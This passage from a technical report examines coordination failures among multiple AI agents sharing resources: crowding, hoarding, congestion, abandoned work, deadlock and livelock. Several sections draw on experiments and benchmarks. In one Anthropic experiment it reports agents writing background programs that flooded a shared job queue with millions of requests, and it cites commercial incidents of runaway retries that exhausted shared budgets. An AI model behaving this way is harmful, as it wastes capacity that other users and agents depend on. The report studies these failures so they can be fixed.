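Li and colleagues do not measure how likely this scenario is, but it shows how the two problems can combine. The cars bring different habits from training and then keep adjusting to one another on the road. Traffic law specifies which side to drive on, but not how firmly to brake or how large a gap to accept.

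### Agents trained alike

If all the cars came from one company, they would behave alike. That helps when agents need to take the same action and hurts when they need to take different ones.

The standard example of the second kind is the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) recounts that El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, had Irish music every Thursday. People enjoy going only if the bar isn't too crowded, and they must decide independently whether to go. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they all stay away if they expect a crowd and all go if they expect the bar to be empty.

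Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the minority game. In each round, an odd number of players choose one of two sides. Those on the less popular side gain a point, and the rest lose one. With 11 players, at most five can win, so the best possible average is −0.09 points per player. Players who toss coins average −0.25, because the split is often more uneven than five to six. Players who all reason the same way from the same history can average −1.

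Old information makes such crowding worse. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg studied this in a model that Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out. Many agents choose between two resources, and how good each resource is depends on how many agents are using it. Let f be the fraction using the first resource, α the rate at which agents reconsider, and ρ the probability that an agent who reconsiders will pick the first resource, given what it knows about f. If that knowledge is τ units of time old, then

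df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

When agents have accurate, current information, f settles at the value where both resources are equally good. When the information is delayed, agents keep leaving a resource after it has stopped being crowded, because their information still shows it as crowded. They then crowd the other resource and switch back too late. Depending on the delay and the payoffs, f may swing back and forth or become chaotic.

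Hogg and Huberman found that a mix of strategies can stabilize the system. In one example, agents could choose among 100 strategies that used information between 5 and 45 time units old, and more agents adopted the strategies that earned more. At first 99% of the agents used the freshest information, and the system was chaotic. As they spread out over the other strategies, the system settled down because they no longer all reacted at the same moment, even though some were now using older information.

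Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents and saw sudden bursts of instability interrupt stable periods. Many different mixes of strategies keep the system stable, so agents can keep changing strategies with no visible effect until the mix drifts into one that makes the system unstable. When agents switched strategies faster, the system recovered sooner but the bursts happened more often.

Language models can start making identical choices after a single round. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so two rounds would have been enough. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected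 then all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. The work took four rounds, and all 12 groups followed the same sequence. When the agents could not see the request counts, most of those that A rejected tried it again, and the jobs finished sooner.

The same researchers tested 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini on two identical roads. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the fraction of drivers on that road, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. All the agents could see their own recent trips, and some groups received a daily message as well:

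| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

When agents received no message, almost all of them changed roads each morning, so the jam moved with them. When they received the warning, about 96% stayed on one road for all 100 rounds of the test because they expected the other to be crowded, which it never was. At a typical split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched.

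This failure therefore differs from Pigou's example, where every driver is on the quickest road available, because the agents did not do well even by their own measure. Here an even split between the two roads is both the best plan and the equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1, and a designer who relied on it would have expected no loss. Yet the agents' trips took about 1.6 times as long as necessary.

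People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and these tendencies roughly cancelled out. The comparison is not exact, because the people played at a different time and for money. The effect also varied among models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither group became stuck on one road.

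Less formal observations support this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 30 agents based on the same model started work on a game together, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned one another about.

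Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two network users' choice of software. They could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Agents that always make the same choice either all cooperate or all defect, and they would all be better off cooperating, so their similarity could have helped them here. In another test, agents with no other way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue.

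Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. The examples are also mostly single cases without a comparison group. The examples are most relevant to companies that start many copies of one agent with the same instructions, which is common.

### Whether smarter agents do worse

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each used a small language model to predict demand from recent numbers. Johnson compared five kinds of population, from simple identical agents to varied ones that learnt from experience and formed groups ("tribes"). The simplest population overloaded the resource least often when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but the most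 elaborate ones did best when there was more room. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population, which an operator can know in advance, determines whether sophistication helps.

The result depends heavily on what counts as simple. Johnson's simplest agents toss a coin weighted to match the ratio of capacity to population. With seven agents and room for one, each tries with a probability of one in seven, and more than one tries in about 26% of rounds, whereas the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. But whoever weighted the coins knew the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not, and had in effect solved the coordination problem for the coin-tossing agents.

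Johnson's data also don't show that diversity is always harmful when resources are scarce. Adding different models made overload more common among agents that did not learn, but less common among identical agents that learnt, which were the worst population of all. The experiment also did not really vary intelligence, since all the models were tiny, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, and separate code formed the tribes. Johnson replies that small devices without a reliable connection would run models like these. This is a fair defence of the set-up, but it doesn't justify the paper's title.

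For larger models, Johnson relies on *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). With four agents and room for two, a group of larger models that included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by fair coin toss would do so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned to the agents, which could matter a great deal. In their tests with three agents and room for one, groups of cautious agents caused overload in 25% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%, a far wider gap than between large and small models.

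Coin tosses are also an unfair standard for agents told to maximise their own points. An agent scores by using the resource when there is room or by staying away when it is overloaded. If all four agents try to use the resource with the same probability, that probability must be about 65% for none to gain by changing its own, and the resource is then overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is close to that. Most of their gap from the coin tosses could therefore come from the difference between the local and global objectives, and only the larger models did clearly worse than self-interest would predict.

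In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents play the minority game with the same instructions and varied only how many used the stronger of two Gemini models. A single strong agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the weaker ones. The advantage disappeared with two or three strong agents, and with six, the strong agents scored 0.33 less than the weak ones. When all 11 used the strong model, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, while 11 weak agents lost 0.26.

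A simple model explains the reversal. Suppose each weak agent picks a certain side with probability ½ + ε, and each strong agent predicts this and picks the other side with probability q. Strong agents win as long as the weak agents' combined lean outweighs their own. The two are equal when the strong agents' share of the population is

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts the turning point at 14%, or between one and two agents out of 11. Beyond that point, the strong agents make up the crowd, so they lose more the more reliably they make the same choice.

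The study has only one to three runs for each mix, and the single strong agent's advantage is within the margin of error. The reversal with six strong agents is easier to trust, but it may not be due to skill, because six agents that share any rule will be in the majority whenever they act together. Chong and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to sharing a model and suggest testing this with a group of mid-range agents.

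Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. On the two roads with the warning, it cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its normal reasoning setting, kept crowding onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. Together, these studies support the claim that agents waste scarce capacity when their choices are too similar, and that a more capable model can make those choices more similar. This claim is narrower than the one in Johnson's title.

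### When diversity helps and when it harms

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarity between models helps when agents must agree and hurts when they must differ. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city. When the goal was to give the same answer as another player, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When the goal was to give a different answer, two copies matched 27% of the time and two people 4%. Pairing different models or making their output more random made matches rarer in both cases, which harmed the first task and helped the second.

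So diversity helps when agents share a resource with limited capacity but hurts when they need a common convention. It can also help when agents pool information. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one firm's agent reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both agents read the same documents, the figure falls to 69%, because they make the same mistakes about the same people.

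Copies of the same model can provide this variety if each receives different information. Agents can avoid one another if they are different enough or can choose at random. Copies that have the same information and follow a fixed rule all make the same choice, which is also why identical agents get stuck in the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about diners who share forks.

Ezaki and colleagues tested this with nine agents that still had jobs to process and one round left. Server A had room for six and server B for two. The agents had all learnt that A was working again after a failure. Each then saw a number with no explanation of what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The full set of numbers was the same in both conditions, so only the grouping changed. The average number of jobs completed, out of a possible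 eight, was:

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The overall share of requests to each server barely changed between the last two columns, but the requests were better spread within each group. However, Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every request to A in all three conditions, and GPT-6 Luna sent nearly all of its requests there. In Chong and colleagues' minority game, private random numbers did not restore the strong agents' advantage, and few choices followed the numbers.

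A shared rule for using the numbers also worked for Haiku. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A. Sol and Haiku followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. When the rule assigned only low-numbered agents to B and let the others choose, Luna did worse than with no rule, because too many of the others also chose B. The successful version needed both kinds of coordination, because the agents all followed one convention but applied it to different numbers.

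Adding different agents to a group may help some members much more than others. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 copies of GPT-5.4 mini and five people on the two roads with the warning, the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with about 96 for 20 copies. The people soon learnt to take the road that the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80.

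## How resources are wasted

In the two-road tests, agents lost time by crowding onto one road while the other stood almost empty. Agents can also waste resources in other ways, for example by reserving capacity that nobody uses or by doing the same job twice. Four kinds of waste are worth separating because each needs its own measurement and fixing one may cause another. For example, reservations prevent conflicts over access but allow agents to hoard capacity.

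| Kind of waste | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse | Agents together use more of a resource than is worthwhile | Total benefit as a share of the best possible total |
| Hoarding | An agent holds capacity that it isn't using while another agent waits | Reserved but idle capacity, counted only while someone is waiting |
| Duplicated or abandoned work | Agents repeat one another's work, or finish work that nobody uses | Share of completed work that is repeated or dropped |
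| Contention | Agents spend effort on getting access, through retries, polling and messages | Attempts per success, or the share of traffic that consists of repeats |

### Overuse

Suppose n agents share a resource and agent i chooses how much of it to use, x_i. Let X be their total use. Each unit of use is worth a − X, so it is worth almost a when the resource is nearly untouched and nothing once total use reaches a. Agent i's payoff is

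u_i = x_i(a − X)

The resource might be a fishery, where each boat catches less as the number of boats grows, or a processor that slows down as jobs pile up. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) presents the game with a = 1.

If G is the sum of the payoffs, then G = X(a − X). G is highest at X = a/2, where it equals a²/4, so a planner would stop at half the maximum use.

Agents that choose for themselves go further. One more unit brings agent i a gain of a − X, but it also takes 1 off the value of each of the x_i units the agent already uses. The agent stops when the two are equal, at x_i = a − X. Since a − X is the same for everyone, all the agents use the same amount and X = n·x_i. Therefore

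x_i = a/(n + 1),  X = na/(n + 1),  G = na²/(n + 1)²

Dividing this G by the best total, a²/4, gives the share that the agents keep, 4n/(n + 1)².

| Number of agents | Total use, as a share of a | Share of the best total kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% (8/9) |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% |

With two agents and a = 12, joint earnings are highest when each agent uses 3 units and earns 3 × 6 = 18. If one of them raises its use to 4, it earns 20 and the other drops to 15. At equilibrium, each uses 4 units and earns 16. The loss grows with the number of agents because an extra unit reduces the value of every agent's use, but the agent adding it counts only the reduction in its own. With ten agents at equilibrium, nine-tenths of the reduction falls on the others.

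The price of anarchy, here the best total divided by the equilibrium total, is (n + 1)²/(4n) in the commons, which has no upper limit. In selfish routing with linear delays, it never exceeds 4/3 for small drivers or 5/2 for large ones. The difference arises because the routing models fix the number of trips, so drivers may choose the wrong road but cannot add traffic. In the commons, each agent decides how much to use, and total use rises until there is hardly anything left to gain. The shape of the curve doesn't explain the difference, since the value of the commons also falls linearly.

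The price of anarchy should be read with some care because, as *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* points out, adding a constant to every payoff changes it. With ten agents and a = 100, the equilibrium total is 826 and the best total is 2,500, so the agents keep 33% of the best total. If each agent also receives 250 from elsewhere, the totals become 3,326 and 5,000, and the share rises to 67% although the agents lose as much as before.

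It also matters whose payoffs the total leaves out. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* presents the same game as competition between firms, where x_i is a firm's output and a − X is its profit per item. "Overuse" then means that the firms produce more and sell at lower prices. They would earn more by holding back, as the German petrol stations did, but their customers would pay higher prices.

Fixing the amount of work does not always limit the loss either. In *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, Kishor and Niyogi (2026) studied users who divide a fixed flow of jobs among servers of different speeds. Average time at a server is 1/(capacity − load), so it rises steeply as the server fills. They proved that, compared with the best plan, selfish users put more load on the fast servers and never use more servers, and that the price of anarchy can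 be arbitrarily large.

In one example, a great many small users share ten servers. One server can process 100 jobs a second, the other nine can process 1 job a second each, and 99 jobs arrive every second. If all the jobs go to the fast server, leaving the other nine idle, they take 1/(100 − 99) = 1 second on average. A job sent to an idle slow server would also take 1 second, so no user gains by moving. The best plan moves about 4 of the 99 jobs per second to the slow servers. Those jobs then take 1.9 seconds on average and the rest take 0.19, which reduces the overall average to 0.26 seconds. The average time at equilibrium is therefore 3.8 times the best possible. This ratio can be made arbitrarily large by making the fast server faster, adding more slow servers and raising the load to match.

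### Hoarding

Hoarding leaves a resource underused, even when every unit is taken. Hammond and colleagues imagined every AI assistant in a town reserving a table at every restaurant. If the town has 20 restaurants with ten tables each, the first ten assistants take all 200 tables. Their users will sit at ten of them, so 95% of the reserved tables will stay empty, and the eleventh user cannot book dinner anywhere.

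An agent that holds a processor through an idle hour may be acting sensibly by its own measure. It weighs the loss from keeping the processor against the expected loss from releasing it, which is the chance of not getting it back multiplied by the loss from the resulting delay. It ignores the losses to agents waiting in the queue. Hoarding also encourages more hoarding, because resources become harder to get back as more agents hold on to them, which gives each agent more reason to keep its own share. Quotas are one way to interrupt this cycle.

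Idle capacity alone isn't evidence of hoarding. In a network that runs well below capacity, the spare capacity keeps delays short and nobody is waiting for it. Measuring hoarding therefore requires recording who is waiting as well as what is idle. Server logs often show only what is idle, since an agent that gave up and went elsewhere may have left no trace.

### Contention and the congestion collapse of 1986

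In October 1986, the flow of data between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. This was the first of a series of "congestion collapses" on the Internet. The cables still worked, but the computers at either end had filled them with useless copies of data, as Jacobson (1988) explained in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*.

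A computer that uses TCP sends data in packets and waits for the receiver to acknowledge each one. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, it assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. The standard suggested waiting for twice the average round trip, but Jacobson calculated that this works only while the network is less than about 30% full. On a busier network, round trips vary more, by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity, and many packets that seem lost are only stuck in a queue. Each sender then adds a second copy to the queue that is delaying the first. The queue grows, more packets arrive late, and the senders make more copies.

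Each computer could not see the queue, so sending again was a reasonable way to get its own data through. The collapse could happen without greedy users. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in the revised *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, blamed much of it on the obvious ways of programming TCP, which reacted to congestion in exactly the wrong way. By then, routers commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets because they had no room to store them.

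The remedy was for senders to treat a lost packet as a sign that the network was full, and to send less. On most routes, far fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a missing packet probably meant congestion. After a loss, a sender now halves the amount of data it keeps in transit. While everything arrives, it increases that amount by about one packet per round trip. If it has to resend the same packet repeatedly, it waits exponentially longer each time. New connections start with a single packet and build up. The retransmission timer has also been improved to account for variation in the round-trip time as well as its average.

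Queues in a congested network lengthen exponentially, so senders must cut their traffic at least as quickly to stop them growing. They increase it slowly because a network is easy to fill but hard to drain. Jacobson therefore rejected the more symmetrical idea of increasing traffic by a fixed percentage, which would have made traffic swing wildly and let less data through.

Jacobson tested the change with four transfers of a megabyte each over one link, which could carry 25 kilobytes a second:

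| | Without backing off | With backing off |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Of these, sent again | 4,000 | 89 |
| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |

The old senders sent 25% more traffic than the link could carry, so a queue formed and some packets were discarded. If the senders had resent only those packets, the link would still have been full of useful data. But most of the waste came from resending packets unnecessarily, which took up about a quarter of the link's capacity.

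Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* gives these methods part of the credit for the Internet's later success. It also describes a large improvement in 1994, when a version of TCP called Vegas began using rising delay as a warning, so senders could slow down before packets were lost. However, all these methods depend on senders choosing to use them. In the two-user network example, the defective software doesn't back off, and its user gains when others do. Jacobson noted that the computers at the ends can keep traffic within capacity but cannot make the shares fair, because only the routers between them have information about all the flows.

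### A flooded job queue

AI agents can produce the same kind of waste in a few hours. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second for the system to take their jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

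Agents that poll a queue send extra requests to be first when a place opens, whereas the computers in 1986 sent copies because they treated the originals as lost. If an agent's chance of getting the next place equals its share of all requests, ten agents that poll equally often each have a 10% chance. One that doubles its rate raises its chance to about 18%, but if they all double their rates, each is back at 10% and the system has twice as many requests to reject. An agent that slows down alone lowers its own chance, so none has an incentive to do it, just as neither network user wanted to give up the defective software.

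The figure comes from a single run, and Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it measures the effort the agents spent, not the jobs they lost. If rejecting a request takes almost no resources, the harm may be small. If requests use the same bandwidth as the jobs, the flood of requests reduces the capacity the agents are competing for. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

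Runaway retries also occur outside experiments. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with language-model agents in commercial use, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. When agents share a token budget, one agent's loop can use up what the others need. The catalogue doesn't count the runs that went well, so it can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are.

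### Abandoned work in a shared codebase

Programmers who share a codebase usually copy the main version, change their copy and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change back. If two of them change the same lines, the first to merge has no trouble, but the second has a conflict and must either rework the change or abandon it. The first has little reason to care about the second's wasted work.

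Anthropic tested how well groups of 10 to 80 agents handle such conflicts. Each group had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic recorded the fraction of pull requests merged by the end. It also measured code sharing, which is how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents. A score of 0 means that no other agent contributed to those files.

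| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A small fraction, falling steeply as groups grew | Agents changed the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Hardly any |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher than for the other newer models |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, about a dozen per agent, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 80 agents form 3,160. If every pair is equally likely to edit the same lines, eight times as many agents produce about 70 times as many conflicts.

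Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided the conflicts by keeping to their own files. This keeps work from being thrown away, but it is more like running separate projects in one repository than teamwork, and two agents can still write the same feature in different files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Anthropic also tried telling the agents which kinds of team to form and making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference.

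None of the groups produced a good game. The games ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces, so merged changes may be wasted work too. The merge rate measures how much work the agents dropped, but someone still has to judge whether the rest was worth doing.

### Repeated steps

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of language-model teams into 14 types, in a scheme called MAST. One type is step repetition, in which an agent repeats completed steps without making progress. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of all labelled failures in the final version of the study, which covers 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems. In an earlier version, with just over 200 runs, the figure was 17.1%.

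The 15.7% is a share of failures, not of runs, since one run can contain several failures. OpenAI's o1 model assigned most of the labels. In a check against human experts, it agreed with 94% of their judgements but found only 77% of the failures they had marked. The teams of agents used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current agents repeat themselves. However, Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not be enough, and they traced the repetition partly to rigid turn-taking in the systems' design.

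Their scheme also leaves out inefficiency in runs that succeed. In one run, a supervising agent needed the first ten songs of a playlist. It received one song in each of ten exchanges with the agent in charge of the music service, although a single request could have fetched all ten. Cemri and colleagues report that such inefficiencies sometimes multiplied time or cost by ten or more.

The figure also does not transfer easily to agents with different owners, because most of the systems in the study were teams with one task and a shared record of the work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires a shared process and so does not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Such agents can still duplicate one another's work, as the 18 agents that chose the same branch name nearly did, but finding this duplication requires comparing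 agents with one another rather than searching one record for loops.

### When repetition is useful

A repeated step is wasted only if its result could not have changed what anyone did next. By this standard, it is wasteful to resend a packet that has already arrived, but not to recheck a server that was down five minutes ago, even if it is still down.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the same 14 types to 310 runs in which newer models diagnosed faults in computer systems, and found a good deal of useful repetition. More than 90% of the successful runs by Kimi-K2 included step repetition, often because the agent was checking whether a repair had worked. For Gemini-3-Flash, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports step repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Sebin and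 colleagues suggest that this model sometimes fails because it checks too little. An operator who penalises every repeated action could therefore make the agents worse, although the comparison doesn't prove that repetition helps, since longer runs have more chances to repeat a step. Incorrect verification was a better sign of failure than repetition in all three models tested.

Redundancy between agents pays when they make different mistakes, as with the hiring agents that read different documents about the same applicants.

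In Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a group of 45 Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. Within the directories that the separate agents had to search, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group used about a third as many tokens per flaw overall, but roughly half of its finds lay outside those directories.

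Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The separate agents had repeated some of the group's work, but they also found nine flaws that the group had missed. The 12 duplicates were also needed to estimate how thorough the group's search had been. The group had found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, or 57%, which suggests that it had missed many other flaws in the same directories.

Some waste comes from finding out how much capacity is available. When one of two senders sharing a link finishes, half the capacity lies idle, and the remaining sender gets no signal that it is free. Jacobson explained that the sender can discover this only by sending a little more and seeing whether the packets arrive. Eventually it sends too much and loses a packet. Some of the 89 repeated packets in the four-transfer test resulted from this probing. If a network has no losses at all, its users may have stopped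 looking for spare capacity.

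## Deadlock and livelock over shared resources

In a deadlock, every agent in a group is waiting for another in the group, so none can proceed. By contrast, a congested network still delivers some data, and a flooded job queue still accepts an occasional job. A deadlock can occur when two coding agents both need to change a settings file and a database file, and must lock each file before editing it. If agent A locks the settings file and agent B locks the database file, each then waits for the other file. Neither will release its lock until it has finished, so both wait indefinitely.

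### Four conditions and a graph

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) identifies four conditions that together produce a deadlock. Removing any one of them prevents deadlock.

| Condition | In the example | A rule that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one agent at a time can lock a file | Let both agents edit a file at once |
| Holding while waiting | A keeps the settings file while it waits for the database file | Agents must claim everything they need in one step |
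| No forced release | Nobody can take a lock away from an agent | An agent that is refused a lock must give up those it has |
| Circular wait | A waits for B, and B waits for A | All agents must lock files in the same order |

A wait-for graph shows the circular wait, using a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. In the example, one arrow runs from A to B and another from B back to A, forming a loop. If B needed only the database file, it would have no outgoing arrow. It would finish and release the file, and A could carry on. A loop always means deadlock when there is only one of each resource and the other three conditions hold. If there are several interchangeable copies, deadlock is possible but not certain, because an agent outside the loop may release a copy that an agent in the loop is waiting for.

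Neither agent requests more resources than exist, and if A had locked both files before B started, they would not have deadlocked. A deadlock can therefore go unnoticed through many tests until the timing happens to cause it. The agents in this example cannot back out. If an agent could yield but would rather the other did, the standstill is strategic and has different causes.

### Five philosophers and five forks

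Edsger Dijkstra illustrated the problem in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* using five philosophers. They sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, alternate between thinking and eating, and each need two forks to eat. If all five get hungry at once and each picks up the fork on the left, no forks remain. Each philosopher then waits for the neighbour on the right, so the wait-for graph is a ring of five arrows.

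In the dining philosophers problem, none of the philosophers eats because they all make the same move at the same moment and cannot all eat at once. Similar symmetry caused the trouble when 16 copies of a language model all sent their jobs to the same server.

This deadlock can't occur if the forks are numbered 1 to 5 around the table and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered fork first. Four of them still start on the same side, but the one between forks 5 and 1 starts with fork 1, on the other side.

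Dijkstra proves in *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* that deadlock cannot occur, for any number of agents and resources, if every agent requests numbered resources in increasing order. A deadlock would require a loop of agents, each waiting for a resource held by the next. Each agent waits only for a resource numbered higher than any it holds, so the numbers would have to rise at every step around the loop, which is impossible because the loop ends where it began. The agents need not communicate or know what the others are doing, but they must all use the same numbering.

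Dijkstra called the trick ugly because the numbering is arbitrary. The trick can also be slow. If all five philosophers reach for their lower-numbered forks at once, the one between forks 4 and 5 eats while each of the others waits for a neighbor to finish. They then eat one after another, although the table has enough forks for two to eat at a time.

Preventing deadlock doesn't guarantee that every philosopher eats. If philosophers may pick up forks only when both are free, they can't deadlock, but a philosopher's two neighbours can take turns eating so that both forks are never free at once. This is called starvation. Dijkstra's preferred solution is a queue, in which a philosopher who gets hungry waits for any neighbours who are already hungry or eating. Each philosopher then waits only for those who got hungry earlier, so no cycle of waiting can form. The queue needs a separate mechanism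 to stop two neighbours from joining at exactly the same moment.

### Prevention, avoidance and recovery

Fixed numbering is a form of prevention, which means designing the system so that one of the four conditions can never hold. The alternatives in the table have drawbacks. Agents cannot safely share a file while one of them is updating it. If they must claim everything they need at the start, they may hold resources for a long time without using them. Taking a processor away from an agent is easy because the computer can save and restore the processor's state, but taking away a file is harder when the agent is halfway through an edit.

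Avoidance allows all four conditions but refuses any request that might lead to a deadlock. The best-known method is Dijkstra's banker's algorithm, in which each agent declares in advance the most it could ever need. Suppose two agents share ten processors. A may need up to eight and holds four, B may need up to seven and holds two, and four are free. This state is safe because A could take all four, finish and return its eight, leaving enough for B. Now B asks for one more. Granting it would leave three free, while each agent might still need four, so neither could be sure of finishing. The algorithm therefore makes B wait, even though four processors are idle. If B would never have needed all seven, the delay is unnecessary.

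A 2026 University of Virginia course text says its author knows of no modern software that uses the banker's algorithm. Programs often can't predict the most resources they will need, and the number of programs keeps changing. According to the text, operating systems more often detect a deadlock, kill one of the programs and restart it.

Detection with recovery lets deadlocks happen, then searches for them and breaks them. Coffman and colleagues suggest assigning a penalty to taking back each resource, then choosing the set with the lowest total penalty that breaks the deadlock. Taking a lock from an agent in the middle of an edit may leave the file inconsistent, and killing the agent throws away its work. Rewinding the agent to an earlier point is possible only if it has done nothing irreversible since.

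When agents belong to different owners, it may be that nobody knows what each agent holds and wants, so nobody can draw the graph needed to detect a deadlock. An operator can then only guess, for instance by assuming a deadlock when nothing has happened for some time, although a slow agent looks the same from outside.

### Livelock

In a livelock, agents keep reacting to each other but make no progress. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives the example of two storage machines that need the same shelf. Each backs away to let the other in, both return, and both back away again. Dining philosophers can do the same if each puts down the left fork whenever the right one is missing and they all try again at the same time. A poor recovery method can therefore turn a deadlock into a livelock.

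A wait-for graph may not reveal a livelock, because the agents keep dropping the claims that would form a loop. An operator has to measure completed work instead. Making the agents choose at random usually ends the livelock. If two agents each toss a coin to decide whether to proceed or wait, they choose differently half the time, and then one gets through. The chance that they fail ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

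### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. In each run, five copies of a model play the philosophers for up to 30 turns. Each agent sees the state of the two forks beside it and chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. In the main version, all five choose at once, and if two reach for the same fork, the agent with the lower number gets it. An agent that has both forks at the end of a turn eats and puts them back. A run counts as deadlocked if every agent holds exactly one fork at the end of any turn.

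The instructions explain what a deadlock is and tell every agent to avoid it, maximise the group's total meals and share them fairly. This gives all the agents the same objective, so any failure is miscoordination.

| Player | Runs | Deadlock rate (95% interval) | Meals per turn | Deadlock rate when agents act one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 0.46 | 60% |
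| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59–88) | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% (5–30) | 0.30 | 0% |

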